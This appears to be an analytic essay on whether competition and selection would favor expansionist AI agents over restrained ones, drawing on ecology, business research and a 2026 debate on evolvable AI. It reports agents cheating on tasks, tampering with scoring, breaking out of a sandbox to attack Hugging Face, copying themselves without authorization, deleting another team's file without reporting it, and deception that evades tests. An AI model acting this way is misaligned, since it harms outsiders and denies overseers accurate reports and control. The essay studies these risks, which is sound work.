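However, the model treats capacities as fixed, while expansionists try to raise theirs. Suppose they build more data centers, and each new expansionist still takes 0.3 of a place from the bounded agents. Once the expansionists' capacity passes 333, the bounded agents die out. If that capacity grew by 5% a year from 200, it would pass 333 in about ten years. Lasting coexistence therefore requires either a ceiling on expansionists or growth that draws on things bounded agents don't need.

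The conclusion of the argument from selection can also hold when the two kinds of agents coexist. In the stable example, expansionists make up almost four-fifths of all agents, and their presence reduces the number of bounded agents by more than half.

### Differences in niche and differences in fitness

The ecologist Peter Chesson divided the mechanisms that help species coexist into two classes. As *On the Sympatric Evolution and Evolutionary Stability of Coexistence by Relative Nonlinearity* explains, equalizing mechanisms reduce the difference in fitness between species, which slows exclusion. Stabilizing mechanisms raise a species' fitness when it becomes rare, so its numbers recover. A species with its own food source has this protection, because each member gets more of that food when the species is rare.

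In the Lotka–Volterra model, the overlap between the two niches is √(ab), and the expansionists' fitness advantage is (K/L)√(b/a). Bounded agents survive if this advantage is smaller than 1 divided by the overlap.

| Bounded places each expansionist takes | Niche overlap | Expansionists' fitness advantage | Advantage at which bounded agents die out | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 1.55 | 2.58 | Both survive |
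| 0.6 | 0.55 | 2.19 | 1.83 | Bounded agents vanish |

Copying a rival's strategy is an equalizing mechanism, so imperfect copying slows the bounded agents' decline without stopping it. Perfect equality would stop it, but *Different but equal* argues that such equality is highly improbable among species with different traits, because their advantages and disadvantages would have to cancel exactly. The same is probably true of agents, so bounded agents can't count on coexisting with expansionists forever unless they have a niche of their own.

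The niche has to be large enough to offset the rival's advantage. *Stable coexistence of equivalent nutrient competitors through niche differentiation* describes experiments with two species that used different parts of the underwater light spectrum. The species were about equally good at competing for phosphorus, and when they did, the difference in light use seems to have helped both persist. But one species was much better at competing for nitrogen, and in that case the difference in light use wasn't enough to save the other.

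### Where restraint wins in space

The Lotka–Volterra equations assume that every agent competes equally with all the others. If agents compete mainly with their neighbors, natural selection can favor restraint itself. Werfel, Ingber and Bar-Yam (2015), in *Theory and associated phenomenology for intrinsic mortality arising from natural selection*, simulated this on a grid:

1. Each site is empty, holds a resource such as grass, or holds a resource and a consumer living on it.
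2. Resources spread into neighboring empty sites, and consumers reproduce into neighboring sites that hold resources.
3. A consumer may exhaust its site at any step, which leaves the site empty.
4. A consumer may also die of internal causes. Its offspring inherit its death rate and reproduction rate, with occasional mutations.

Selection did not eliminate internal death, even though a consumer that lives longer can have more offspring. Longer-lived mutants left more descendants at first, in some cases for hundreds of generations. But their lineages depleted their surroundings, and shorter-lived consumers from richer areas eventually replaced them.

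Limited lifespans gave a lineage a large advantage. When a single consumer whose descendants could evolve limited lifespans was placed among consumers that could not, its lineage took over the whole population in roughly 1% to 2.5% of trials, a high rate for a lone newcomer. In the reverse experiment, a consumer without internal death never took over in several million trials.

Limited lifespans evolved in almost every variant of the model, including those with sexual reproduction and gradual depletion of resources. They did not evolve when consumers could spread their offspring widely relative to the size of the grid. This mixed the population well, so a lineage that exhausted its sites no longer had to live among them. Very abundant resources also removed the benefit of restraint.

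AI agents probably resemble the well-mixed population. A lineage that ruins one online marketplace by flooding it with spam can start again in another the same day. Hanson's colonists similarly escape the effects of depletion by moving to untouched oases. Restraint is more likely to survive inside a closed network, such as a hospital group's internal systems, where agents that use up a shared budget face the resulting shortage themselves.

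### Businesses that stay small by choice

In human economies, many businesses don't try to grow. *What Do Small Businesses Do?* (Hurst and Pugsley, 2011) used an American survey in which 1,214 people starting a business were asked whether they wanted it to be "as large as possible" or a size they could manage alone or with a few key employees. About three-quarters chose the smaller size, and the median founder expected to have four employees after five years. Half gave reasons for starting the business such as being their own boss or setting their own hours, while only about a third mentioned income.

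These modest aims don't seem to have shortened the businesses' lives. Founders with such personal reasons were about as likely to still be in business four years later as founders with a new product or business idea, and in some comparisons slightly more likely. Founders who wanted their businesses to be as large as possible made up 24% of the original sample and 28% of the 162 whose businesses were still earning money after four years. With so few survivors, this difference could easily be due to chance. Four years is also too short to test whether businesses that stay small can last for good.

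Small businesses are common, but they don't hold most resources. In 2007, firms with fewer than 20 employees made up 90% of American firms with paid staff, but had only about 20% of the employees and 15% of the sales. Their share of employees was much higher in some trades, averaging 48% in skilled crafts such as plumbing and painting.

Owners may also keep a business going when a profit-seeking investor would close it. Hurst and Pugsley suggest that someone who values independence can tolerate poor earnings, since money is only a small part of the reward. In the model in their later paper, *Wealth, Tastes, and Entrepreneurial Choice* (2016), people with such tastes choose small firms, and wealthier people are more inclined to start businesses even when borrowing is easy. The survival of small firms may therefore depend partly on owners who can afford to give up income. An AI agent doesn't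 give up income for independence, so its principal would have to accept the lower return.

A steady supply of new founders also keeps small businesses common. A new plumber doesn't inherit modest ambitions from an earlier plumbing firm. People could sustain bounded agents in the same way, by continuing to create them. In the example where each expansionist takes 0.6 of a place from bounded agents, bounded agents die out without new arrivals. But if their numbers grow by 10% a year when they have plenty of room, and people add one more each year, about 26 remain indefinitely because the arrivals replace those lost to competition.

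### Specialists beside giants

Large firms can also leave room for small ones without intending to. Glenn Carroll, who studies how populations of organizations change, explains this with his theory of resource partitioning. Generalist firms compete for the center of a market, where most customers are and where large-scale production is cheapest. The biggest eventually drive out the others, but find it too costly to serve all the customers the losers leave behind. Small specialists can then take over the edges of the market.

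In *Long-Term Evolutionary Change in Organizational Populations*, Carroll (1996) predicts from this that when a few large firms dominate a market, more specialists should enter it and fewer should fail. He cites supporting studies of newspapers, winemaking, car manufacturing, banking and several other industries.

American brewing is the best-known case. The number of brewing firms rose from 43 in 1983 to more than 1,400 by mid-2000, although giants such as Anheuser-Busch and Miller still dominated the market (George 2002, for Stanford's business school). Nearly all the newcomers were small breweries that emphasized craftsmanship and taste. There were 9,578 craft breweries in 2025, after 481 closed that year, according to Axios' *Craft beer's decline sets new records in 2025* (2026).

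Craft brewers' share of the American beer market has remained small but steady. Their output fell 5.1% in 2025, while the whole market shrank by 5.7%. Just Drinks' *Craft outpaces US beer market* puts their share of beer volume at 13.3%, compared with 13.2% a year earlier. That figure overstates the smallest brewers' share, since the craft total includes large companies such as Yuengling and Boston Beer.

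The big brewers tried to take over the niche. George reports that some of their specialty beers were as good as the small brewers' and more consistent, but the big brewers couldn't stop the small firms from spreading. Many drinkers wanted beer from a small, independent producer and reacted against the large companies. Some large brewers hid their links to their specialty brands, and supporters of the small breweries worked to expose those links.

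A firm in this kind of niche can benefit from staying small. In UC Davis' *Research Offers Caution for Craft Breweries*, Carroll's co-author Anand Swaminathan advises successful small breweries to be careful about expanding, because an authentic local identity is one of the main reasons for their success. But the preference for small firms is far from universal. In Hong Kong, people associated home brewing with uneven quality and poor hygiene, and small American airlines benefited from advertising their ties to large ones.

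### Owners who want a company to last

Some companies have owners whose main aim is to preserve them. Industrial foundations, for example, are non-profits that own a business, usually donated by its founder, and have no shareholders to demand dividends. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, estimated that 30% of foundation-owned companies in Denmark survive beyond 40 years, compared with 10% of other Danish companies.

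Part of this difference comes from the way foundations acquire companies. A founder often hands over a business that is already about 30 years old, so companies that failed early never become foundation-owned. But even among companies that reached age 30, 30% of the foundation-owned ones were gone by age 60, compared with 80% of the others. Founders may still choose foundation ownership for companies that were already likely to last. Foundation-owned companies were also not significantly less likely than family-owned ones to close or merge in a given year.

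These companies are poor models for an agent that stops acquiring resources. They averaged 817 employees, compared with 38 at other firms, and relied less on debt. They look more like the firms in Dutta and Radner's model that survive by keeping more of their earnings. Their record suggests that an owner with a limited aim can last in a competitive economy, though it may do so by building a large company.

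### Which niches AI agents would have

Bounded AI agents could find niches in specialized tasks and in roles where people want an agent they know and trust. But all agents need computing power and energy, and growing ones also need capital. If computing power is the only limit and every agent uses the same amount, each agent takes one place from the other type, so a and b both equal 1. Coexistence would then require K to be both larger and smaller than L, which is impossible.

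In practice, agents or their principals pay for computing power, and an agent in a good niche can earn or save enough to cover it. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent rents chips for $10,000 a year each, and each one saves the hospital $50,000 a year. An expansionist would keep renting chips for less and less valuable work until the last one barely covered its rent, so the hospital could easily outbid it for the few chips it needs. Rents would have to rise fivefold before they used up the hospital's savings. At 30% a year that would take about six years, or longer if the agent needed fewer chips each year.

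General-purpose agents are a greater threat to specialists. *Niche width and scale in organizational competition* (Carroll and Kovács, 2010) describes a computer model with three main outcomes. If size brings a strong advantage, large organizations dominate. If serving many kinds of customers makes an organization worse at serving each of them, narrow specialists spread. If both effects are strong, large generalists and small specialists coexist.

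Skill alone is unlikely to protect many bounded AI agents from generalists for long. The same model can schedule operations for a hospital and check contracts for a law firm, with different prompts and tools. Its developer can spread the cost of training over both customers, while a specialist developer has to recover it from one. Private data, a professional license or a long relationship with a customer would be harder than skill for a newcomer to copy.

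An expansionist agent could also fill a secure niche. A hospital that needs scheduling will pay whichever agent does the work, including an expansionist that does it well and reinvests the fees. Bounded agents have a niche of their own only if customers prefer an agent that doesn't expand and can identify one. Beer drinkers had campaigners to tell them who owned a brand. A hospital would have to find out who controls its agent and what happens to the fees, and it might not care as long as its operations ran on time.

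## Do the people who build, buy and deploy agents select for restraint?

The people who build, buy and deploy agents help decide which agents get copied. A hospital does this when it renews its contract with one scheduling agent and drops another, as does a developer who chooses between two versions of a model, or a company that writes one prompt for ten thousand sales agents. If these people consistently prefer restrained agents, successors will inherit restraint, and competition between agents will strengthen it. Expansionist agents will benefit instead if people prefer agents that grow, or don't check whether an agent is restrained.

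People currently control most of the copying of agents, so their preferences matter a great deal. They tend to punish agents that cause trouble for them, but have much less reason to punish an agent that grows at someone else's expense.

### The case that competition loosens control

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition would push firms to give up restraint even if hardly anyone wanted that. His argument runs roughly as follows:

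1. A firm gives an AI agent narrow tasks and checks its work. After months without a correction, the firm stops checking, because checking costs money.
2. The firm then sets vaguer tasks. Instead of describing each advertisement in detail, a manager asks for a new campaign based on whatever worked before. So that the agent can carry out its own plans, the firm allows it to spend company money, direct other AI systems, and recruit or dismiss staff.
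3. Some firms weaken the agent's constraints, for example by replacing "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". The looser agent has all the options of the stricter one, plus some profitable extra ones.
4. Firms that refuse to follow lose business, and developers copy the designs that succeed.

Hendrycks calls the resulting agents selfish, meaning that they spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. If a company can easily switch off one agent but would halt production by switching off another, it will probably keep the second, even though nobody designed that agent to resist shutdown.

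Vague tasks could supply the open-ended goals that premise 1 requires, and dependence on an agent would lower the removal rate. The step about constraints is weaker. Suppose that breaking a rule earns $100,000 and the fine is $500,000. If the authorities catch one offender in ten, the looser agent gains an average of $50,000 per violation. If they catch one in four, it loses an average of $25,000, so an agent that weighs the expected fine against the gain would obey the rule too and have no advantage over the stricter one.

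### Breeding instead of natural selection

Boudry and Friederich's main reply to Hendrycks uses a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian. It is most Darwinian when copying is faithful but not perfect, when small changes in a trait make small differences to success, and when individuals succeed because of their own features rather than luck. Boudry and Friederich argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more intelligent agents direct it. AI developers design changes whose effects they can partly predict, and decide which versions to release. The choice of what to release matters more, because it determines what counts as success even when the changes are random.

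Dog breeding shows how much human choice can change which traits selection favors. Breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, so meekness and obedience helped a dog leave descendants. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because both meet Lewontin's conditions. Boudry and Friederich answer that his prediction of selfishness holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the winners.

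But what breeding produces depends on what the breeders want, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. People have also bred dogs to fight. If an army selected AI systems for lethality, the systems would be domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense, because people would control their reproduction, but they wouldn't be safe. An investor who keeps whichever agents earn the highest returns is also a breeder, selecting for expansion. The comparison with domestication is therefore a better answer to fears of AI rebellion than to the argument about open-ended goals, since many owners would like their agents to keep growing.

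Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems could be a grave danger if they "went feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing for money and computing time. They doubt that even this would lead to blind evolution, because intelligent systems might plan their own successors. But those systems could still design their successors to expand.

### The 2026 exchange over evolvable AI

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in *PNAS* about AI systems that can evolve. In their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating,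 parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

The two sides agree on much. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the three researchers accept that keeping breeder-like control would make catastrophe less likely. Boudry, writing in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), agrees with them that debates about AI risk focus too much on the point at which AI matches human intelligence. They disagree mainly about whether breeders can keep control of what they breed.

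Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that farmers bred livestock for traits that left human control intact, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability. They expect this to make the systems better at deceiving people and escaping control, according to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a long version of his *PNAS* commentary, Boudry replies that people have bred chess programs for ability for decades without finding them harder to control. That shows that ability alone doesn't make a program try to escape control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so its record is weak evidence about agents that write software and hold bank accounts.

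The three researchers also warn that imperfect control selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a hundred variants of an agent misbehave, one of them only in ways a test can't detect. If each round of testing removes nine-tenths of the other 99, about one of those is left after two rounds. The test has removed 98 of the hundred variants, but it can't detect one of the two that remain. Repeating the same test won't remove that variant, and if developers then copy it widely, they may end up with more misbehavior than they started with.

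Boudry accepts this reasoning for agents that have gone feral, and thinks some probably will, by accident or through malice. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has run for decades without a catastrophe. But he and Friederich had noted that most computer viruses don't mutate, so their history is a limited guide to agents that do.

### What breeders cannot see

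In July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry added in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding itself can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, developers have to judge them by outward behavior, and behavioral tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

For example, suppose an agent does something disastrous once in every 100,000 tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give it ten million tasks a day, it will cause about a hundred disasters daily. The developer would need about 300,000 tests to have a 95% chance of catching even one failure beforehand. Those tests would help only if the agent behaved the same way in them as it does for customers.

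Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replied that breeders have long worked like this, selecting dogs for thousands of years by their looks and behavior without knowing anything about genes. He grants that this is "not without risk", and he and Friederich had already mentioned potato varieties that unexpectedly turned poisonous. The comparison is fair, but it understates the problem of scale, because a developer who misses a flaw in a model may copy it into millions of agents, far more than the single vicious dog a breeder might produce.

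Tests are even less reliable if agents conceal what they do. Boudry denies that today's language models deceive people for their own ends. He argues that deceivers in biology gain descendants by deceiving, but that a deployed model's future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone. That may be true of a single deployed model, but it is less convincing when a developer compares several candidates and releases the one with the best test results. A candidate whose errors are hard to spot then has a better chance of being released and used by millions of people, even if it has no goals.

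Boudry answers that developers retrain models when they find deceptive behavior, so deception reduces a model's chances. How well this works depends on how much deception they find. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, reports that all five tried to cheat, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. For example, they searched the internet for solutions or attacked systems outside the task. The models didn't always admit to breaking the rules when researchers asked, and researchers couldn't find every case by reading the models' written reasoning either. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds, because the AI monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some.

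Researchers have also reported tests in which AI systems copied themselves without authorization. Müller and colleagues think this could lead from breeding to an uncontrolled ecosystem, and they call for regulation before the danger is obvious. Boudry objects to their appeal to the precautionary principle because banning a technology can also lead to deaths, but he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. A regulator would still have to decide when breeding has turned into an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that this decision requires measurable limits.

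### What buyers reward

A buyer who wants reliability has good reason to avoid an agent that exceeds its instructions. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects public complaints about AI agents from software forums and similar sites. An automated classifier labeled 43% of the 3,607 reported incidents as overeagerness, by far the largest specific category, and 17% as destructive actions. It labeled only 6% as reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole to get credit for a task without doing it properly.

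These are unverified reports from people who chose to post them, so the percentages don't measure how often agents misbehave. The reports do suggest that users notice and resent overreach, at least when it affects their own work. It's less clear that they resent it enough to switch agents. The classifier rated almost four-fifths of the incidents as harmless or easy to recover from, and a customer may tolerate many of these from an otherwise useful agent.

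Restraint also takes up employees' time. Suppose an agent asks an employee for approval ten times a day, each request takes three minutes, and the employee's time costs $60 an hour. Over 250 working days, the requests cost $7,500. A buyer would save money by letting the agent act alone if that caused an average of $5,000 of damage a year, but not if it caused $20,000. This reasoning is close to the first step of Hendrycks's argument, and it implies that buyers will remove oversight fastest from the agents that have behaved best so far. Buyers would give little weight to a rare but catastrophic failure until one happened.

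Buyers can reward flattery without meaning to. Boudry describes current systems as obedient and helpful to the point of sycophancy, which he takes as evidence of domestication. Flattery could protect an expansionist agent, though it doesn't make an agent expansionist. A manager who enjoys an agent's praise, or believes its cheerful account of its own work, is less likely to replace it. The *PNAS* paper adds that online platforms may select agents for engagement or for slipping past filters, even if the original developer selected for docility. Boudry compares this to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive. He considers such selection harmful, but still a case of people breeding for what they want.

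Profit is the criterion most likely to favor expansion. A hospital judges its scheduling agent by whether operations start on time, and once they do, it gains nothing from the agent's further growth. An investor judges a trading agent by its returns and always prefers higher ones. If the investor copies the most profitable agents and lets them reinvest, selection will favor expansionist behavior even though a person makes every decision about copying. Customers will therefore probably favor restraint in some jobs and expansion in others, so the agents that manage the most money might be expansionist even if most agents are restrained.

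Buyers could hold expansionists back if enough of them switched to bounded agents. Suppose that every customer reviews its agent once a year, and that a review detects an expansionist half the time. If a quarter of the customers who detect one switch to a bounded agent, they remove 12.5% of expansionist resources a year. That is enough to overcome a growth gap of 8 percentage points, but not one of 30. If only a tenth switch, expansionists with an 8-point growth advantage would settle at about 36% of all resources. Switching would do little to an agent that had built up its own funds, because it removes only the resources that a customer can take away.

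### Whether developers are breeding out cheating

On 1 December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave in the company's tests. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times.

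| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These results give Boudry and Friederich some support. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Claude Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, as one would expect if developers were selecting against cheating. The estimates are quite uncertain (the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), but not uncertain enough to explain the largest differences. The models that cheated least are also among the most capable, so selection for ability has not consistently made cheating more common. AISI also thinks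 that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, not only on how capable it is.

The same results show that very large differences in cheating rates can persist under competition. If buyers strongly punished cheating, one might expect developers to have fixed a model with a rate of 50% or more before releasing it. Perhaps buyers couldn't see the rates, or cared more about price and speed. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes the tracker as a way for companies to judge the risk of deploying particular models. The tracker is only days old, so nobody can yet tell whether it has changed what companies buy. A good test would compare sales of models with similar prices and abilities before and after Gray Swan published their scores.

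Even buyers who read the scores may find them hard to act on. Faisal reports that the models rank quite differently on resistance to indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Google's newest models were among the strongest. A company worried about outsiders hijacking its agent could reasonably choose a model that cheats more. Vaid found in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) that agents working in teams often copy a teammate's cheat even after a reviewer has rejected it, which also makes bad behavior harder to eliminate.

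An agent that rarely cheats can still have an open-ended goal. It could spend years honestly turning its profits into more data centers, whereas an agent that cheats might do so only to finish a small task and then stop. Gray Swan's benchmark measures whether agents respect the limits of a task. That matters for premise 4, because an agent that respects limits should be easier to stop, but it provides little evidence about which agents would keep growing if their principals told them to.

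### Harm to people who are not customers

In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, a user asks an agent to free up space in storage that several teams share. Faisal describes a run in which the agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The user got the space and had no reason to complain. A manager may find out and correct the agent if both teams work for the same company, but if the file belongs to another company, the buyer has nothing to gain from correcting it.

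Suppose an agent saves its buyer $1,000 a month by using up shared resources, at a cost of $3,000 to everyone else. The buyer will renew the contract, and other buyers will want the same agent. Buyers would stop only if they cared about the people who lose the $3,000, or if those people could make them pay for it.

Boudry and Friederich use aviation to show that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete on their safety records, and the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, which exposed serious security failures, contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Airline crashes, however, harm the airline's own customers. Their example of nuclear power is a closer match for harm to outsiders, since an accident can injure neighbors who buy their electricity elsewhere. Nuclear power has become one of the safest energy sources, under strict safety standards. Boudry and Friederich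 say safety depends on consumer preferences, regulation and liability. When the victims are not customers, it has to depend mainly on regulation and liability.

They also concede that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor. Engineers can list the ways a reactor fails, such as loss of coolant, and write rules for each. A general-purpose agent can cause harm in many more ways, including some that nobody has thought of.

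Publicity sometimes protects outsiders, because the victim of a break-in can identify what happened and say so in public. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later.

An agent's expansion often causes no incident that would put customers off. If fast-growing agents bid up the rent of AI chips, for example, everyone who rents chips pays a little more, while the principals of the expansionist agents get richer. Customer choice is therefore weakest against the kind of growth that the argument from selection predicts.

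### When anyone can copy the model

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can retrain or withdraw the model, changing or removing every copy at once. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run, alter and share the model, and the developer can't recall it. Thousands of users then control copying instead of one company, although chip owners still decide how many copies run.

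Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this looks more like ecology than animal husbandry. Boudry replies that domestication normally involves many breeders. Many medieval farmers bred crops without a central plan, and breeders with different tastes produced many kinds of dogs. He thinks this variety makes AI systems less likely to converge on a single selfish type.

Variety protects against one developer's mistake spreading everywhere, but much less against expansionist agents outgrowing the rest, because a few are enough for selection to favor. Suppose a thousand groups begin with equal resources, and 999 breed agents for restraint while one breeds them for expansion. If nobody removes the expansionist agents, they will hold half of all resources after about 86 years if they grow 8 percentage points a year faster than the others, or after about 23 years if they grow 30 points faster.

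Open release also makes it easier to borrow improvements. According to Open Forum, the *PNAS* paper compares this to the way bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated strains, and suggests that a language model could find and add the code it needs to survive. Borrowing makes it harder for one lineage to win, but it lets a useful trait, such as a prompt that makes agents grow faster, spread through all of them. A technique that keeps agents restrained can spread the same way if people want it.

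The open-weight models in Gray Swan's test, from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, were among those that cheated most. Two closed models cheated more, so openness alone doesn't determine how an agent behaves. But customers can try to train away restraints they dislike in an open-weight model, and a developer who later discovers a dangerous flaw can't make anyone install the fixed version.

An agent might eventually need neither a developer nor a customer. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, a post on LessWrong, predicts that agents will become reliable and cheap enough to earn more than they cost with very little oversight. Such an agent could pay for its own computing power and, if nobody prevented it, for copies of itself. The copies that earned more would then multiply faster, whether or not anyone had chosen them for any other trait. The company renting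 out the computers could still cut them off, but it would lose a paying customer.

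## What has happened when AI agents were put under selection in experiments?

Researchers have built small populations of AI agents in which agents that earn more leave more copies, or in which users imitate whoever earns more. Behavior in these populations changed quickly, sometimes in ways that nobody had rewarded. The experiments give premise 3 some support, since traits written into a prompt passed to successors. They provide less evidence about premise 2, because none compared bounded goals with open-ended ones.

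### A market with bankruptcies

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran populations of 20 agents that all used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their prompts. Each run worked as follows:

1. Every agent starts with 1,000 units of currency. In each of 25 rounds, all the agents face the same arithmetic problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936), and earn 100 units for submitting any answer.
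2. In one market, a wrong answer costs 500 units. In the other, errors cost nothing, but the agent pays 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it writes.
3. An agent whose balance falls below zero goes bankrupt and leaves the population.
4. Its replacement receives a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. A language model does the rewording without knowing what the market rewards.

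The agents didn't know how the market paid them either. They received no feedback and had no memory, so they couldn't plan a strategy. People set the payment rules but didn't pick the survivors, which puts the experiment somewhere between the breeder and ecosystem scenarios.

To break even, an agent had to get 80% of its answers right in the first market or write no more than 100 tokens per answer in the second. At the start, the average agent was far from either threshold and lost more than 200 units a round, enough to bankrupt it in about five rounds. The table gives averages over ten runs.

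| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The neutral condition has no payments or bankruptcies. Two random agents leave each round, and reworded copies of randomly chosen prompts replace them. Prompts still vary and pass to successors, but success doesn't affect which agents leave or which prompts are copied. A model that rewords a prompt may tend to make it more careful, and without this comparison, that change could be mistaken for an effect of selection.

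Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral condition, to 67%. With only ten runs, that could be chance, but Pilgrim and colleagues can't rule out a bias in the rewording. It is therefore safer to compare the markets' final accuracy with that of the neutral agents. The market with fines ended 27 points higher, at 94%, and the market with token charges ended 57 points lower. Both differences are statistically significant. Selection may explain only about half of the rise in the market with fines, although the neutral agents went through more rewordings.

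The token charge had the stronger effect on lineages. In eight of the ten runs with the charge, every agent alive at the end descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. The surviving prompts included lines such as "Silence is mandatory", while those in the other market told agents to double-check their calculations. But the average agent in the last round still wrote 160 tokens and lost 60 units, so the population was not yet well adapted to its market.

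### Why accuracy fell when nobody priced it

Correlated traits change together under selection because they share a cause. Claude gets more of these problems right when it writes out its working, which uses more tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, token use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was about as strong in the neutral condition as in the two markets, so it came from the model, not selection.

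Suppose half the agents in a population write out their working, use 400 tokens and get 90% of their answers right. The other half answer immediately, use 80 tokens and get 5% right. With a charge of 1 unit per token, the first half have a net loss of 300 units a round and the second half a net gain of 20. When copies of the second half replace the first, accuracy drops from 47.5% to 5%, even though the market did not select on accuracy.

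An open-ended goal could spread in the same way. If agents that keep looking for more work also tend to keep acquiring resources, customers who reward persistence will spread both traits. Selection might also work against open-ended goals, since a market that charges for computing power could favor agents that finish a job and stop. Nobody can say which is more likely without measuring how these traits are correlated in actual models.

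The token market also shows that a lineage can grow without its agents having growth as a goal. The lineages that took over most completely were made up of the agents that used the least computing power, and none of those agents was trying to expand.

Accuracy can collapse this severely only if customers don't check the work. Anyone who used a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten would soon replace it. But Pilgrim and colleagues point out that in many fields people can't verify the work or don't bother to, and that almost every real AI system faces some pressure to use fewer tokens.

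### When users copy whoever earns more

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied selection by imitation. They simulated 512 users, each of whom picks one of three models and gives it either a collective or a selfish attitude. The models had written strategies for both attitudes in advance, first in words and then as computer code. Groups of users' agents played three games, each lasting 20 rounds:

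- **Public goods:** each player keeps one unit or contributes it. The game doubles all contributions and divides the total equally among the group.
- **Collective risk:** everyone receives two units if at least half the group contributes. Players who don't contribute also keep their own unit.
- **Common pool resource:** players harvest lightly or heavily from a stock that regrows. If everyone harvests heavily from a full stock in the same round, nothing is left to regrow.

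After playing at least four games, each user looks at the earnings of one randomly chosen peer and may copy that peer's model and attitude. The chance of copying is 50% if the two earned the same and rises to 73% at the largest possible difference. Users also occasionally switch model or attitude at random, so without selection about half would be collective on average. Willis and colleagues ran each simulation 100 times, for 2,000 generations each. In the table, welfare is 0% at the lowest possible total payoff and 100% at the highest.

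| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Large groups ended up mostly selfish partly because each player gets back less of what they contribute. In the public goods game, a player who contributes one unit gets back half of it in a group of 4, but only about 3% of it in a group of 64. The net loss is therefore 0.5 units in the small group and 0.97 in the large one.

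That alone would still make selfishness advantageous in small groups. But many of the collective strategies keep contributing only while enough other players do. In a group of four, one player who stops can cause the others to stop too, and then loses the benefit of their contributions, whereas in a group of 64, one player hardly affects the number of contributors.

Small groups also differ more from one another. If half of all users are collective, one in 16 groups of four consists entirely of collective users, and its members can earn up to twice as much as those of an all-selfish group. Other users see those earnings and copy the collective users. The chance that a group of 64 is entirely collective is about one in 18 quintillion. Nearly all large groups have a similar mix, so the main difference users can observe is that selfish members earn more than collective members of the same group.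 Willis and colleagues think this kind of group selection is the likely reason cooperation lasted in the small groups.

An agent's instructions did not reliably predict its behavior. In the common pool game with groups of four, 84% of users ended up with Gemini, split almost evenly between the two attitudes. Gemini's selfish strategies were restrained enough to preserve the stock in small groups, so selection acted mostly on the choice of model.

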